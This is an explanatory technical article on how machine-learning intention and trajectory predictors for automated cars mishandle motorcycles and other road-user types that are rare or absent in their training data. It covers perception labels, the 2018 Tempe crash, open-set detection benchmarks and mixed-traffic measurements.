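# How driving-intention predictors handle road users missing from their training data, such as motorcycles

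## How intention predictors work and how a vehicle type goes missing

An intention predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates what a nearby road user is about to do, such as keep its lane, change lane, turn or yield. Automated cars rely on these estimates because the gap a car is merging into may close within a few seconds. The model learns patterns from recorded traffic. If the recordings contain no motorcycles, the model still makes a prediction when a motorcycle appears, but the prediction is based on how cars behave. E-scooters, auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled motor taxis) and other vehicles pose the same problem when they are missing from the training data. An absent type is a kind of road user with no examples in a model's training data, and a rare type is one with few.

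### From sensors to a plan

When a motorcycle comes up behind an automated car in a traffic jam, about to pass between two lanes of slow cars (lane filtering), the car typically processes the scene in stages. *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes these stages and presents a dataset from Level 5, the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Cameras and lidar (laser ranging) produce raw data, which a perception system turns into a list of nearby objects. A prediction model estimates each object's future motion and intent, and a planner then chooses a collision-free path for the car.

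The prediction model usually receives a type label and a track for each object, without the camera image. The type label is the category perception has given the object (car, bicycle, unknown), and the track is a series of past positions, often with speed and heading. The forecasting part of *Argoverse 2*, a standard public dataset (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), uses this format. Each scene contains five seconds of tracks at ten readings per second, and the model has to forecast the next six seconds. These data omit the dimensions of objects, on the grounds that users can reasonably assume an object's size from its type. If a motorcycle is labelled "car", its assumed width will therefore also be roughly a metre too large.

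In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that many perception models output a probability for every type of road user, but the usual interface passes on only the most likely type, which can change from moment to moment. Perception also cannot pass on a distinction it does not make. In their review *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*, Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues (2019) give the example of a detector with a single label for ambulances and ordinary cars. The predictor then cannot model how an ambulance affects the traffic around it.

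Some predictors don't use the type label. In *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) give their network three seconds of coordinates for the target vehicle and six neighbours, but not their types, so the network represents a motorcycle as a moving point, just as it does a car. The coordinates come from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a collection of vehicle tracks that researchers extracted from video of four American roads in 2005 and 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*.

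In *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Altché and de La Fortelle (2018) added vehicle type as an input, coding motorcycles as −1, cars as 0 and trucks as +1. This improved forecasts of forward speed but not of sideways movement. They suggest the improvement is probably because the types accelerate differently. They too used NGSIM, which holds a few dozen motorcycles at most, so the result mainly concerns cars and trucks.

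### Manoeuvre classes and the softmax

Altché and de La Fortelle distinguish regression models, which output future positions directly, from classifiers, which select from a fixed list of behaviours. Intention predictors are classifiers, and their lists of manoeuvre classes tend to be short. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 17 datasets in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*. They give the same three classes for both NGSIM and highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways: change left, change right and keep lane.

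Deo and Trivedi combine those three with two speed classes, normal driving and braking, which makes six combinations. They label vehicles by fixed rules. A vehicle counts as changing lane from four seconds before it crosses the line until four seconds after. It counts as braking if its average speed over the next five seconds is less than 80% of its current speed.

The network produces a score $z_i$ for each of the $K$ classes, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

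$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes. If the scores for keep lane, change left and change right are 2, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by the total of 8.76 gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Lowering all three scores by ten, as if nothing on the list fitted the track, does not change these percentages, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

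A filtering motorcycle rides along the line between two lanes, so it is neither keeping a lane as a car does nor changing lanes. The network has no "none of these" option, so it must divide 100% of the probability among three classes that do not fit. It may well assign nearly all of it to one class, since the scores can be far apart even for unfamiliar input. A fourth class called "other" would help only to the extent that the developers had suitable examples to train it with.

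Developers don't have to use these classes. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), who recorded highD, wrote their own list of motorway manoeuvres in *The highD Dataset* because they knew of no established one. They define a lane change as crossing the markings and staying in the new lane, so a rider who follows the line between lanes does not count as changing lanes. Hu, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *A Framework for Probabilistic Generic Traffic Scene Prediction*, define intentions by place. Their motorway example has five areas that a vehicle might enter, four in the neighbouring lanes and one in its own, but none for the strip between two lanes. The model then applies a "yield", "pass" or "keep" motion model. Fang and colleagues describe one dataset, BLVD, that has a separate list of eight intentions for people on bicycles and motorbikes, alongside twelve for vehicles and seven for pedestrians.

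### Intentions inside trajectory predictors

A planner needs positions more than it needs the names of manoeuvres, so many systems use a trajectory predictor, a learned model that outputs future positions. Intentions still have a place inside it. Deo and Trivedi's example is a driver closing on a slower car, who could either brake or pull out to overtake. A model that outputs one path tends towards the average of the two, which is to stay in lane without slowing down, and that is the one thing the driver will probably not do. Their model instead forecasts a spread of positions for each manoeuvre class and weights it by the probability of the class:

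$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_i P(m_i \mid X)\, P(Y \mid m_i, X)$$

Here $X$ stands for the tracks so far, $Y$ for the future positions and $m_i$ for the $i$-th manoeuvre class.

Other models have the same structure but don't name the behaviours. Ivanovic and colleagues use 25 unnamed behaviours, which the network learns during training. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) compares models that output six alternative paths, called modes, each with a probability. Benchmarks commonly score only the closest of the six and count a miss if it ends more than two metres from the true position.

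Unnamed modes are more flexible than the three named lane manoeuvres, and one could come to represent filtering, but only if the training data includes examples of it. Otherwise, the weights again add up to 100% across modes learned from cars.

### Three meanings of "missing"

A claim that a system "has no motorcycles" can describe three different situations, and people often confuse them.

If a detector's training data contained no motorcycles, it can only give a motorcycle one of its existing labels, perhaps "bicycle" or "car", or "unknown" if its developers included that option. Ivanovic and colleagues found that 71.8% of the road users in Lyft's dataset were labelled "unknown". That dataset has no motorcycle label, so any motorcycles along the route are recorded as unknowns, cyclists or cars.

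A motorcycle can also go missing when the perception system has a label for it but the predictor's training data contained no motorcycles. The first Argoverse release was close to this case. *Argoverse* (2019) defines "moped", "motorcycle" and "motorcyclist" among the 15 categories of its tracking data, but Wilson and colleagues report that its forecasting data contained only vehicles, a category they list separately from motorcyclists. A car with a detector trained on the tracking data and a predictor trained on the forecasting data could identify a motorcyclist correctly, then pass the track to a predictor that had never trained on one. Adding motorcycles to the detector's training data would not help, because the detector already labels the rider correctly.

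The type may also be present in both sets of training data, but rare. Ivanovic and colleagues recorded traffic in Tokyo with a perception system that does label motorcycles. It labeled about 500, or 0.3% of all road users, and sometimes confused motorcycles with bicycles. A predictor trained on 500 motorcycles has learned something about how people ride them, but possibly not much. Its errors are therefore only indirect evidence of what a predictor trained on none would do.

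### Out-of-distribution input and two kinds of uncertainty

An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the model's training data, but the term isn't very informative unless it comes with a description of how the input differs. For a predictor trained on cars, a motorcycle riding mid-lane at the speed of traffic is out-of-distribution by type, but its track may resemble many car tracks, and the prediction may still be good. A motorcycle filtering between lanes is out-of-distribution by both type and movement. A car on a roundabout is out-of-distribution by road layout if all the training data came from motorways.

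Experiments often change several things at once. Wilson and colleagues tested a forecasting model on Argoverse 2, measuring the distance between its best forecast and the true position after six seconds. The average was 2.91 metres when they had trained the model on Argoverse 2 and 6.82 metres when they had trained it on the older Argoverse. But the two datasets differ in forecast length, cities, method of selecting scenes and types of road user, so the extra error cannot be attributed to missing motorcyclists. Feng and colleagues restricted training and testing to vehicles and still found large drops in accuracy when they moved models between datasets. Changes in place and recording method can evidently reduce accuracy even when there is no new type of road user.

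Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. A predictor might give a motorcyclist behind a slow lorry a 50% chance of passing on the left and 50% on the right. If the training data held 10,000 riders in that position and half went each way, the figure reflects real unpredictability in the traffic, called aleatoric uncertainty. More recordings of the same kind would not reduce it. If the training data held no riders, the same 50% softmax output reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, and recordings of riders would reduce it.

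### How types go missing

Where and when the data was recorded explains much of the absence. Krajewski and colleagues report a "negligible amount of motorcycles" in highD and explain that most of the recording took place in winter. Lyft's fleet collected its data in daytime between October and March, along a single 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto, California. Wilson and colleagues warn against relying on data from wintertime Detroit, noting that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami. They therefore recorded in six cities, but all six are in the United States, which *CAMNet* (2025) lists as a limitation of the dataset.

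Researchers then remove more road users when they prepare the data. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) acknowledges that NGSIM has motorcycles but trains its driver model on the cars alone. Filtering by behaviour can also remove motorcycles, and is harder to spot than filtering by type. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) takes its lane changes from NGSIM vehicles that change lane exactly once, with at least ten seconds of recording before and after. That rule would exclude a motorcycle weaving across several lanes, whatever its label. Both steps are avoidable. *CAMNet*, for example, limits Argoverse 2 to vehicle-like road users and keeps the motorcycles.

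Merging categories is harder to detect than removing them, because the motorcycles may still be in the data under another label. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* (2020) uses a reconstructed version of NGSIM and describes only passenger vehicles and heavy trucks, so the motorcycles may have been removed or relabelled as passenger vehicles. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists three classes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo: vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. *Waymo Open Dataset*, a documentation page for the third-party software library py123d, adds the codes "unset" and "other". These names don't show which class a motorcycle belongs to. Waymo's perception dataset has separate image labels for "motorcycle" and "motorcyclist", so any merging in the motion dataset reflects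 a choice of categories, not an inability to recognise the vehicle.

The table lists the labels in six widely used datasets. NGSIM's official catalogue page does not list vehicle classes, so that row comes from researchers who have used the data. The nuScenes row comes from the comparison in the Argoverse 2 paper.

| Dataset | Type labels | Published motorcycle count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (two motorway sites) | motorcycle, car, truck | at most 68 of 9,206 vehicles | Altché and de La Fortelle; Krajewski and colleagues |
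| highD | car, truck | "negligible", no figure | Krajewski and colleagues |
| nuScenes | 23 object categories, 10 of them evaluated in detection; 1 evaluated in forecasting | none in this source | Wilson and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | no separate label | *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* |
| Argoverse 2 (forecasting) | vehicle, bus, motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian; 5 static types | 39 of 9,955 samples in one evaluation | Wilson and colleagues |
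| Lyft Level 5 | car, pedestrian, cyclist; unknown | no separate label | Houston and colleagues; Ivanovic and colleagues |

The NGSIM figure comes from subtraction. Krajewski and colleagues count 8,860 cars and 278 trucks among the 9,206 vehicles, which leaves 68 of all other types.

Argoverse 2 is the most favourable case in the table, since Wilson and colleagues deliberately selected scenes with rare types such as motorcycles. Even so, motorcyclists make up 0.4% of the samples in that evaluation. A simple baseline method missed 61% of them, against 70% of ordinary vehicles. With 39 motorcyclist samples, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the comparison does not show which of the two is easier to predict.

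These datasets are still in use. *Mind the Noise* (2026) describes Argoverse 2 as widely adopted for training and benchmarking, and the 2025 lane-change framework is trained on NGSIM and tested on highD to see whether its model works on new traffic. Because NGSIM and highD contain almost no motorcycles, a good score on that test is not evidence of how the model would treat a motorcycle.

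## The type label passed from perception to prediction

Many predictors use the type label, so a perception mistake can cause a wrong prediction even when the predictor itself works correctly. A detector trained without motorcycles can miss one, assign it the most similar type on its list, label it "unknown" if its developers included that option, or switch between labels as the motorcycle moves.

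### Four outcomes for an unfamiliar vehicle

If the detector misses the motorcycle, the predictor receives no track and makes no prediction, so later checks have nothing to examine. *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) says that detectors trained on a few types tend to ignore everything else. This is partly because annotators draw boxes around only the listed types, and the detector learns to treat everything outside the boxes as background. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this suppresses the detection of objects nobody annotated. Images that contain motorcycles without boxes may therefore be worse for training than images with no motorcycles, because the detector learns to treat motorcycles as background.

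A forced label is less drastic, but it can still override the motion recorded in the track. Ivanovic and colleagues demonstrated this on a scene with one pedestrian and several vehicles. They labelled every road user "pedestrian" with full certainty and left the tracks unchanged. Their model then predicted walking speeds for the vehicles too. A motorcycle labelled "bicycle" could likewise get a forecast that is too slow, even though its past positions show its real speed.

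In some predictors, the label also determines which part of the model handles the track. Trajectron++, the forecasting model that Ivanovic and colleagues extended, has separate network components for different types. Other designs use a different motion model for each type, such as a "unicycle" model for vehicles, which lets them move only in the direction they are pointing. In these designs, a wrong label changes which movements the model can predict.

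"Unknown" is the most accurate label for a motorcycle that the detector can't name, but it helps only if the predictor can handle it sensibly. Autoware, an open-source driving system, includes a learned predictor that forecasts six possible paths for each road user. According to Autoware Foundation's *autoware_simpl_prediction*, the predictor publishes predictions only for objects with certain labels, which by default are vehicle, pedestrian, motorcyclist, cyclist and large vehicle. An object labelled "unknown" therefore gets no prediction by default. Developers can change the list of labels, and other parts of the software may still treat the object as an obstacle.

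Some systems assume instead that an unknown object is standing still. For a motorcycle filtering through traffic at 30 km/h, that forecast is 25 metres off after three seconds. Labelling the motorcycle "unknown" can therefore produce a worse forecast than wrongly labelling it "bicycle", because the system would expect a bicycle to move.

When an object's label keeps changing, the predictor has each of these problems in turn, and it can also lose its record of where the object has been. Both happened in a fatal crash in 2018.

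### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows, step by step, how an unstable label can ruin a prediction, although no type was missing, since the car's software had labels for both pedestrians and bicyclists. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published the software's labels and predicted paths in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

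The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted several possible paths from a typical goal for that type and the object's tracking history. For an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to continue along the lane.

Two rules weakened this method. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as static, so they counted as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

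The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) when its radar first detected the woman, which put her roughly 110 metres away. NTSB gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
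| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

For more than four seconds, none of the predicted paths crossed in front of the car. Each time the woman's label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no tracking history and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software applied the goal for that type and predicted that she would move along the lane, as if she were riding or driving with the traffic. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it had only a few tenths of a second of tracking history, which is very little evidence that someone is walking across the lane.

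At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The labels were only one factor in the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber's setup also disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Even a steady "pedestrian" label would not have guaranteed a good prediction, because the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal away from crosswalks. But if the software had kept that label, it could have predicted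 a crossing from the pedestrian's observed speed.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version contained several changes and also labeled her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the previous positions contributed.

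Keeping the history is still a clear improvement for motorcycles. It requires no motorcycle data or correct label, only a tracker that recognises the motorcycle as the same object over time. If a filtering motorcycle's label alternated between "car" and "bicycle", software with the old rules could predict that it would stop abruptly or settle into a lane. A predictor with the full track would at least have evidence that the motorcycle was moving steadily between the lanes.

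A predictor can also lose an object's history when the label has not changed. Autoware's learned predictor stores past positions itself, and Autoware Foundation notes that it removes the history of objects that are absent from its incoming data. If perception briefly loses a motorcycle and the tracker does not keep reporting it, the predictor has to rebuild the motorcycle's history from scratch.

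### How often labels switch

The best figures come from the Lyft dataset, which includes type probabilities for each road user. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely type changed at least once for 2.1% of the dataset's about 20 million road users, or roughly 430,000.

Most of the common label switches were between "unknown" and a named type. For about 14,500 road users, the label switched from one named type to another. They made up around 3% of the road users whose label switched. Some of these errors happened at short range. In one example the perception system labelled a pedestrian less than ten metres away as a car, and in another it labelled a car about 20 metres away as a pedestrian.

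Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the labels over time with a majority vote over five readings, or half a second, but it corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases. Such a vote removes one or two stray readings, so most of the switches must have lasted longer.

The other 97 to 99% were not necessarily mistakes. When a distant object labeled "unknown" comes closer and is relabeled "car", the switch is a correction, and a vote only delays it. A longer window would remove more of the real errors but also delay more of the corrections, and a predictor that needs an answer within a second or two can't wait long.

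The 2.1% is also weak evidence about motorcycles, because the dataset has no label for them. A motorcycle that looks partly like a bicycle and partly like a car might switch labels more often than average, but these data can't confirm it.

### HAICU and the full set of type probabilities

Perception can pass on a probability for each type of road user instead of a single label. Ivanovic and colleagues built a trajectory predictor called HAICU (Heterogeneous-Agent trajectory forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty) that uses these probabilities. At every time step, it receives them along with the road user's position, velocity and acceleration. If the possible types are car, bicycle and pedestrian, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which a conventional interface would reduce to "car".

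HAICU also receives the tracks and type probabilities of nearby road users. It forecasts a path for each of its 25 unnamed behaviours and weights them much as Deo and Trivedi's model weights its manoeuvre classes, with the type probabilities $\hat{c}$ as an extra input:

$$p(y \mid x, \hat{c}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, \hat{c})\, p(y \mid x, z, \hat{c})$$

Here $z$ is a behaviour, and $x$ and $y$ are again the tracks and the future positions. The type probabilities appear in both factors, so they can change both how likely a behaviour is and the path predicted for it.

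The same network and the same motion model serve every type. The network predicts a velocity $u_t$ for each step, and the model adds the resulting movement to the position $p_t$:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + u_t\,\Delta t$$

This is a single-integrator model, which allows movement in any direction. Ivanovic and colleagues chose it because a road user's type is not known in advance, and a model made for cars would be too restrictive for pedestrians. It also suits an unfamiliar vehicle, because a wrong label cannot impose a car's turning limits on it. However, the network must still supply the velocities, which it learns to predict from the road users in its training data.

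#### The PUP dataset

Lyft's data was a poor test because its probabilities are almost always close to 0 or 1, even for road users whose labels later change. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore released their Tokyo recordings as PUP (Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction), a dataset of 1,637 ten-second scenes with unsmoothed probabilities for 11 types.

They measure the uncertainty of a set of probabilities by its entropy:

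$$S = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

Entropy is zero when one type has all the probability, and about 2.40 when 11 types share it equally. The average in PUP is 1.10 for cars and 1.57 for motorcycles. The motorcycle figure is slightly below the entropy of an even split among five types, so the perception system's type predictions for motorcycles were typically very uncertain, even though it had a label for them.

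The type it rated most likely was still correct 96.8% of the time across all road users, on a separate set of human-annotated data from the same region. Such high accuracy suggests that its spread-out probabilities understate how often it is right. Lyft's probabilities overstate accuracy instead. A predictor trained on one system's probabilities may therefore give the wrong weight to another's, and a developer who replaces the detector would probably have to retrain the predictor.

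#### Results

On PUP, HAICU's most likely path was off by an average of 0.65 metres over three seconds, against 0.75 metres for Trajectron++. Ivanovic and colleagues also tested a one-hot version of HAICU, which receives only the most likely type. Its average error was 0.69 metres, so most of the gain over Trajectron++ does not come from the extra probabilities. On the Lyft data, where the probabilities carry little extra information, the two versions of HAICU were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.44 metres.

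Individual cases can improve much more. For one vehicle with an entropy of 2.06, the error at the end of the forecast was 3.9 metres lower with the full probabilities than with the one-hot version.

The results by type are more mixed. This table gives the average error in metres after three seconds on PUP, from the results of Ivanovic and colleagues:

| Type | Trajectron++ | HAICU, most likely type only | HAICU, all probabilities |
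|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Large vehicle | 1.54 | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Bicycle | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Motorcycle | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The full probabilities helped with bicycles and made almost no difference for cars. For motorcycles, the one-hot version did better, and full HAICU was no better than Trajectron++. The whole dataset has about 500 motorcycles and 15% of the scenes were set aside for testing, so the motorcycle results probably come from fewer than 100 riders, and the differences may be noise. Still, the results don't show that passing on the full probabilities helps with motorcycles, a class that both perception and the predictor had trained on.

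The comparison also leaves label switching partly untested. Trajectron++ needs a fixed type, so Ivanovic and colleagues gave it the label that most often ranked as most likely for each road user. A car on the road can't choose a label this way because it would need to know the later labels in advance.

#### What the probabilities cannot express

The probabilities cover only the types on perception's list. Suppose the list has cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and a motorcycle gets 50% car and 50% bicycle. A half-hidden bicycle might get the same probabilities. They correctly describe the bicycle as one of those two types, but the right answer for the motorcycle is "neither", which the probabilities cannot express. Intention predictors have the same gap when a manoeuvre is missing from their list.

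When Ivanovic and colleagues set all the types to equal probability, HAICU's predicted positions spread out. A wider forecast would be reasonable for an unfamiliar vehicle, but HAICU would produce one only if the classifier gave mixed probabilities. The classifier could instead assign a motorcycle a 95% probability of being a bicycle, and HAICU would then predict its motion much as it would a bicycle's.

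If motorcycles are missing from the labels but present in the predictor's training tracks, a network like HAICU might still learn that objects labeled as a mixture of "car" and "bicycle" often move in a certain way. This can't work for a type that is also absent from the tracks.

If the list of types includes "unknown", the perception system can assign probability to it when a road user fits none of the other types. Like an "other" manoeuvre class, the "unknown" type needs training examples, and PUP has only about 200.

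### Detectors that can flag a new type

To report "neither", perception needs a detector that can recognise when an object is outside its list, which researchers call open-set recognition. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) explains that this involves two separate tasks in traffic scenes. The detector must distinguish all objects, familiar or not, from the background, and it must flag the unfamiliar ones without mislabelling the rest. A detector that fails at the first task misses the motorcycle, and one that fails at the second gives it a label from the list. In open-world detection, the detector also learns the new types afterwards.

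*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for such detectors, counts these two failures separately. It also groups unknown objects as near, far or farther, based on how similar in meaning they are to the known types. A motorcycle would surely be a near case for a detector that knows bicycles and cars, and the obvious danger is that the detector would force it into one of those known types.

#### Finding objects without naming them

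One approach is to train the detector to recognise what objects in general have in common. Schmarje and colleagues train their detector to predict how much of each candidate box a real object fills, and use that share as a score for whether the box contains an object. They also add a class for objects outside the normal driving types, and mix in images from other fields so that the detector trains on a wider variety of objects.

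Flagging more objects also tends to produce more false alarms, which the usual score does not count. Many studies report unknown recall, the share of annotated unknown objects that the detector finds. As *NEST* (2026) points out, a detector could cover the image in a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown" and find nearly everything. Researchers use this score anyway because annotators have marked only some of the unknown objects in the test images, so a box that looks like a false alarm may contain a real object.

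*NEST* addresses this problem partly by comparing detectors that make the same average number of "unknown" predictions per image. In that comparison, its own detector finds 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as two earlier ones, RandBox and OrthogonalDet. *Beyond Known Objects* addresses the problem with better annotation, introducing a test set with over four times as many annotated unknowns as the one it extends.

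#### Flagging unknown vehicles in 3D

A predictor needs positions in metres, which a box in a camera image does not provide. He et al. tested 3D detection on the nuScenes driving dataset. They trained the detector with labels for cars, pedestrians, bicycles, construction vehicles and barriers, and treated motorcycles, trucks, buses, trailers, traffic cones and debris as unknown.

Their method works in two stages. A lidar network first proposes boxes based on shape and position alone, and gives each a score $s_{obj}$ for how well it seems to fit an object. The method then checks how strongly the camera network responds to the same place. A strong response, $s_{fea}$, suggests something similar to a known type, so the method looks for boxes that score high on the first measure and low on the second:

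$$s = s_{obj}\,(1 - s_{fea})$$

The ten best candidates become training examples for a new "unknown" class. After training, the detector needs only cameras.

The detector found 31.8% of the unknown objects on average, but its average precision, which falls when false alarms are mixed in with correct detections, was very low at 4.2%. When trained with labels for all the types, the same detector found 52.3% of these objects, with an average precision of 42.6%. Training the detector to flag unknowns did not reduce its accuracy on known types.

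An ordinary detector scored zero in this test, but it has no "unknown" label, so it would have scored zero even if it had found every motorcycle and labelled each one a bicycle. He and colleagues report a single figure, 31.8%, for all six unknown types, which include traffic cones, so their detector may have found a larger or smaller share of the motorcycles.

The training images in this experiment also still contained motorcycles, without labels, and the method could pick them out as examples. *ALOOD* (2026), which detects unknown objects with lidar, is stricter. On nuScenes, it treats nine rarely used categories as unknown and trains only on scenes that contain none of them. This is closer to the situation of a car that encounters a motorcycle on the road after training on data without any.

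Test data with suitable unknown vehicles is still scarce. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, says that formal rules for labelling unknowns in 3D datasets are underexplored. *OpenAD* (2024) adds 6,597 unusual objects in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. Each object has a tag that records whether its type occurs in a given dataset's training data. Some objects are of a familiar type but look unfamiliar, such as motorcycles under rain covers.

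### DriveOSS and the cost of false alarms

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a driving benchmark, shows that flagging unknown objects still needs much improvement. It uses 52 real scenes recorded with lidar and six cameras in clear weather, rain, snow, cloud and darkness. The training scenes contain 19 known classes. The test scenes come from different routes and add unknown objects such as boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping carts, some of which the team placed on or beside the road.

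Each method gives every lidar point a score for how unfamiliar it seems. Yan and colleagues then ask how many known points a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. The best method, LIDO, wrongly flagged 32.66%. The others ranged from about 46% to 100%. (*ALOOD* reports a measure with the same name that works the other way round. It gives the share of unknown objects that pass as known when the detector accepts 95% of the known ones, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

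A car can't brake or swerve for a third of what its lidar picks up. The rarity of unknown points, about 300 per frame in the test scenes, makes the problem worse. When Yan and colleagues set the threshold on one group of scenes and applied it to another, the overlap between the points LIDO flagged and the truly unknown points was 1.07% of the two combined, or roughly 90 false alarms for every correct flag.

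Real systems could do better by grouping points into objects and requiring a flag to persist over several frames. The benchmark tests only single frames, which Yan and colleagues list as a limitation.

Confidence scores from an ordinary classifier were even less dependable. A common method flags points where the highest softmax probability is low. With one of the networks, P3Former, this ranked an unknown point as more suspicious than a known one only 26% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. The network was usually more confident about the objects it had never trained on. The same score reached 79% with another network, so a developer can't assume that it will carry over. (Uncertainty scores inside the predictor are a separate check.)

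The unknown objects in *DriveOSS* are obstacles, not vehicles, so the benchmark does not measure how well these methods would flag a motorcycle. A motorcycle might be harder to flag than a chair, since it looks more like the bicycles in the training data. Motorcycles and motorcyclists are among the 19 known classes, but the results for them are poor. With the flagging threshold applied, LIDO scored zero on both. A method can score zero on a class because it never recognises the class, or because it flags every correctly recognised point as unknown. In either case, the "motorcycle" label would not have reached a predictor.

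### Registering an obstacle without naming it

Occupancy methods depend less on type labels. They divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predict which ones are occupied. A motorcycle occupies some of them even if the system has no label for motorcycles, so the planner can still avoid that space.

Many of these methods also assign a type to each occupied voxel, so the earlier problem returns. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that mainstream methods tend to force unfamiliar objects into known categories. Their system, OccOoD, adds a score for how unfamiliar each voxel seems. They tested it on existing driving scenes to which an image generator had added 26 kinds of unusual object, and on a smaller set of real recordings.

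The scores separated unfamiliar voxels from familiar ones only a little better than chance on two datasets, and slightly worse than chance on a third. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, Zhang and colleagues report 65.5% on one synthetic dataset, 65.4% on the real recordings and 47.9% on the other synthetic dataset. Occupancy methods therefore cannot yet reliably flag a new type. Their advantage is that the planner can avoid any voxel the method marks as full, even without a flag.

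A grid of occupied voxels shows where the motorcycle is now. To predict where it will be in two seconds, the system also has to work out which voxels belong together, follow them from frame to frame and estimate their speed. In the Tempe crash, the car detected an obstacle 5.6 seconds before impact but failed because it did not predict that the obstacle would keep moving across the road.

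## Why a predictor trained on cars misreads a motorcycle

A predictor trained only on cars can misread a motorcycle even when the perception system detects it early, tracks it accurately and labels it correctly throughout. The predictor may misinterpret a familiar cue, assume a car's limits on movement, have no manoeuvre class for what the rider is doing, or mispredict how nearby drivers will react.

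Studies of mixed traffic show how far riders differ from car drivers. *Beyond Lanes* (Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues, 2026) analysed drone recordings of about 550 metres of a six-lane road in Chennai, India, at peak hours. The traffic was congested. Cars averaged 2.0 metres per second, and two-wheelers (motorcycles and scooters) averaged 2.5. In this table, "spread" means the standard deviation.

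| Measure | Two-wheelers | Cars | Auto-rickshaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average width (m) | 0.74 | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| Spread of sideways speed (m/s) | 0.248 | 0.090 | 0.152 |
| Spread of sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Spread of forward acceleration (m/s²) | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.395 |
| Median time gap when following steadily (s) | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| Median gap when stopped (m) | 0.55 | 1.32 | 0.83 |

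Two-wheelers vary only about a fifth more than cars in forward acceleration, but almost three times as much in sideways speed. The largest differences are therefore in sideways movement and spacing, which lane-change predictors depend on heavily.

### A sideways drift that no longer means a lane change

When a car moves steadily away from the centre of its lane, it is usually leaving the lane, but a motorcyclist making the same movement may be about to filter between lines of traffic or may just be changing position within the lane.

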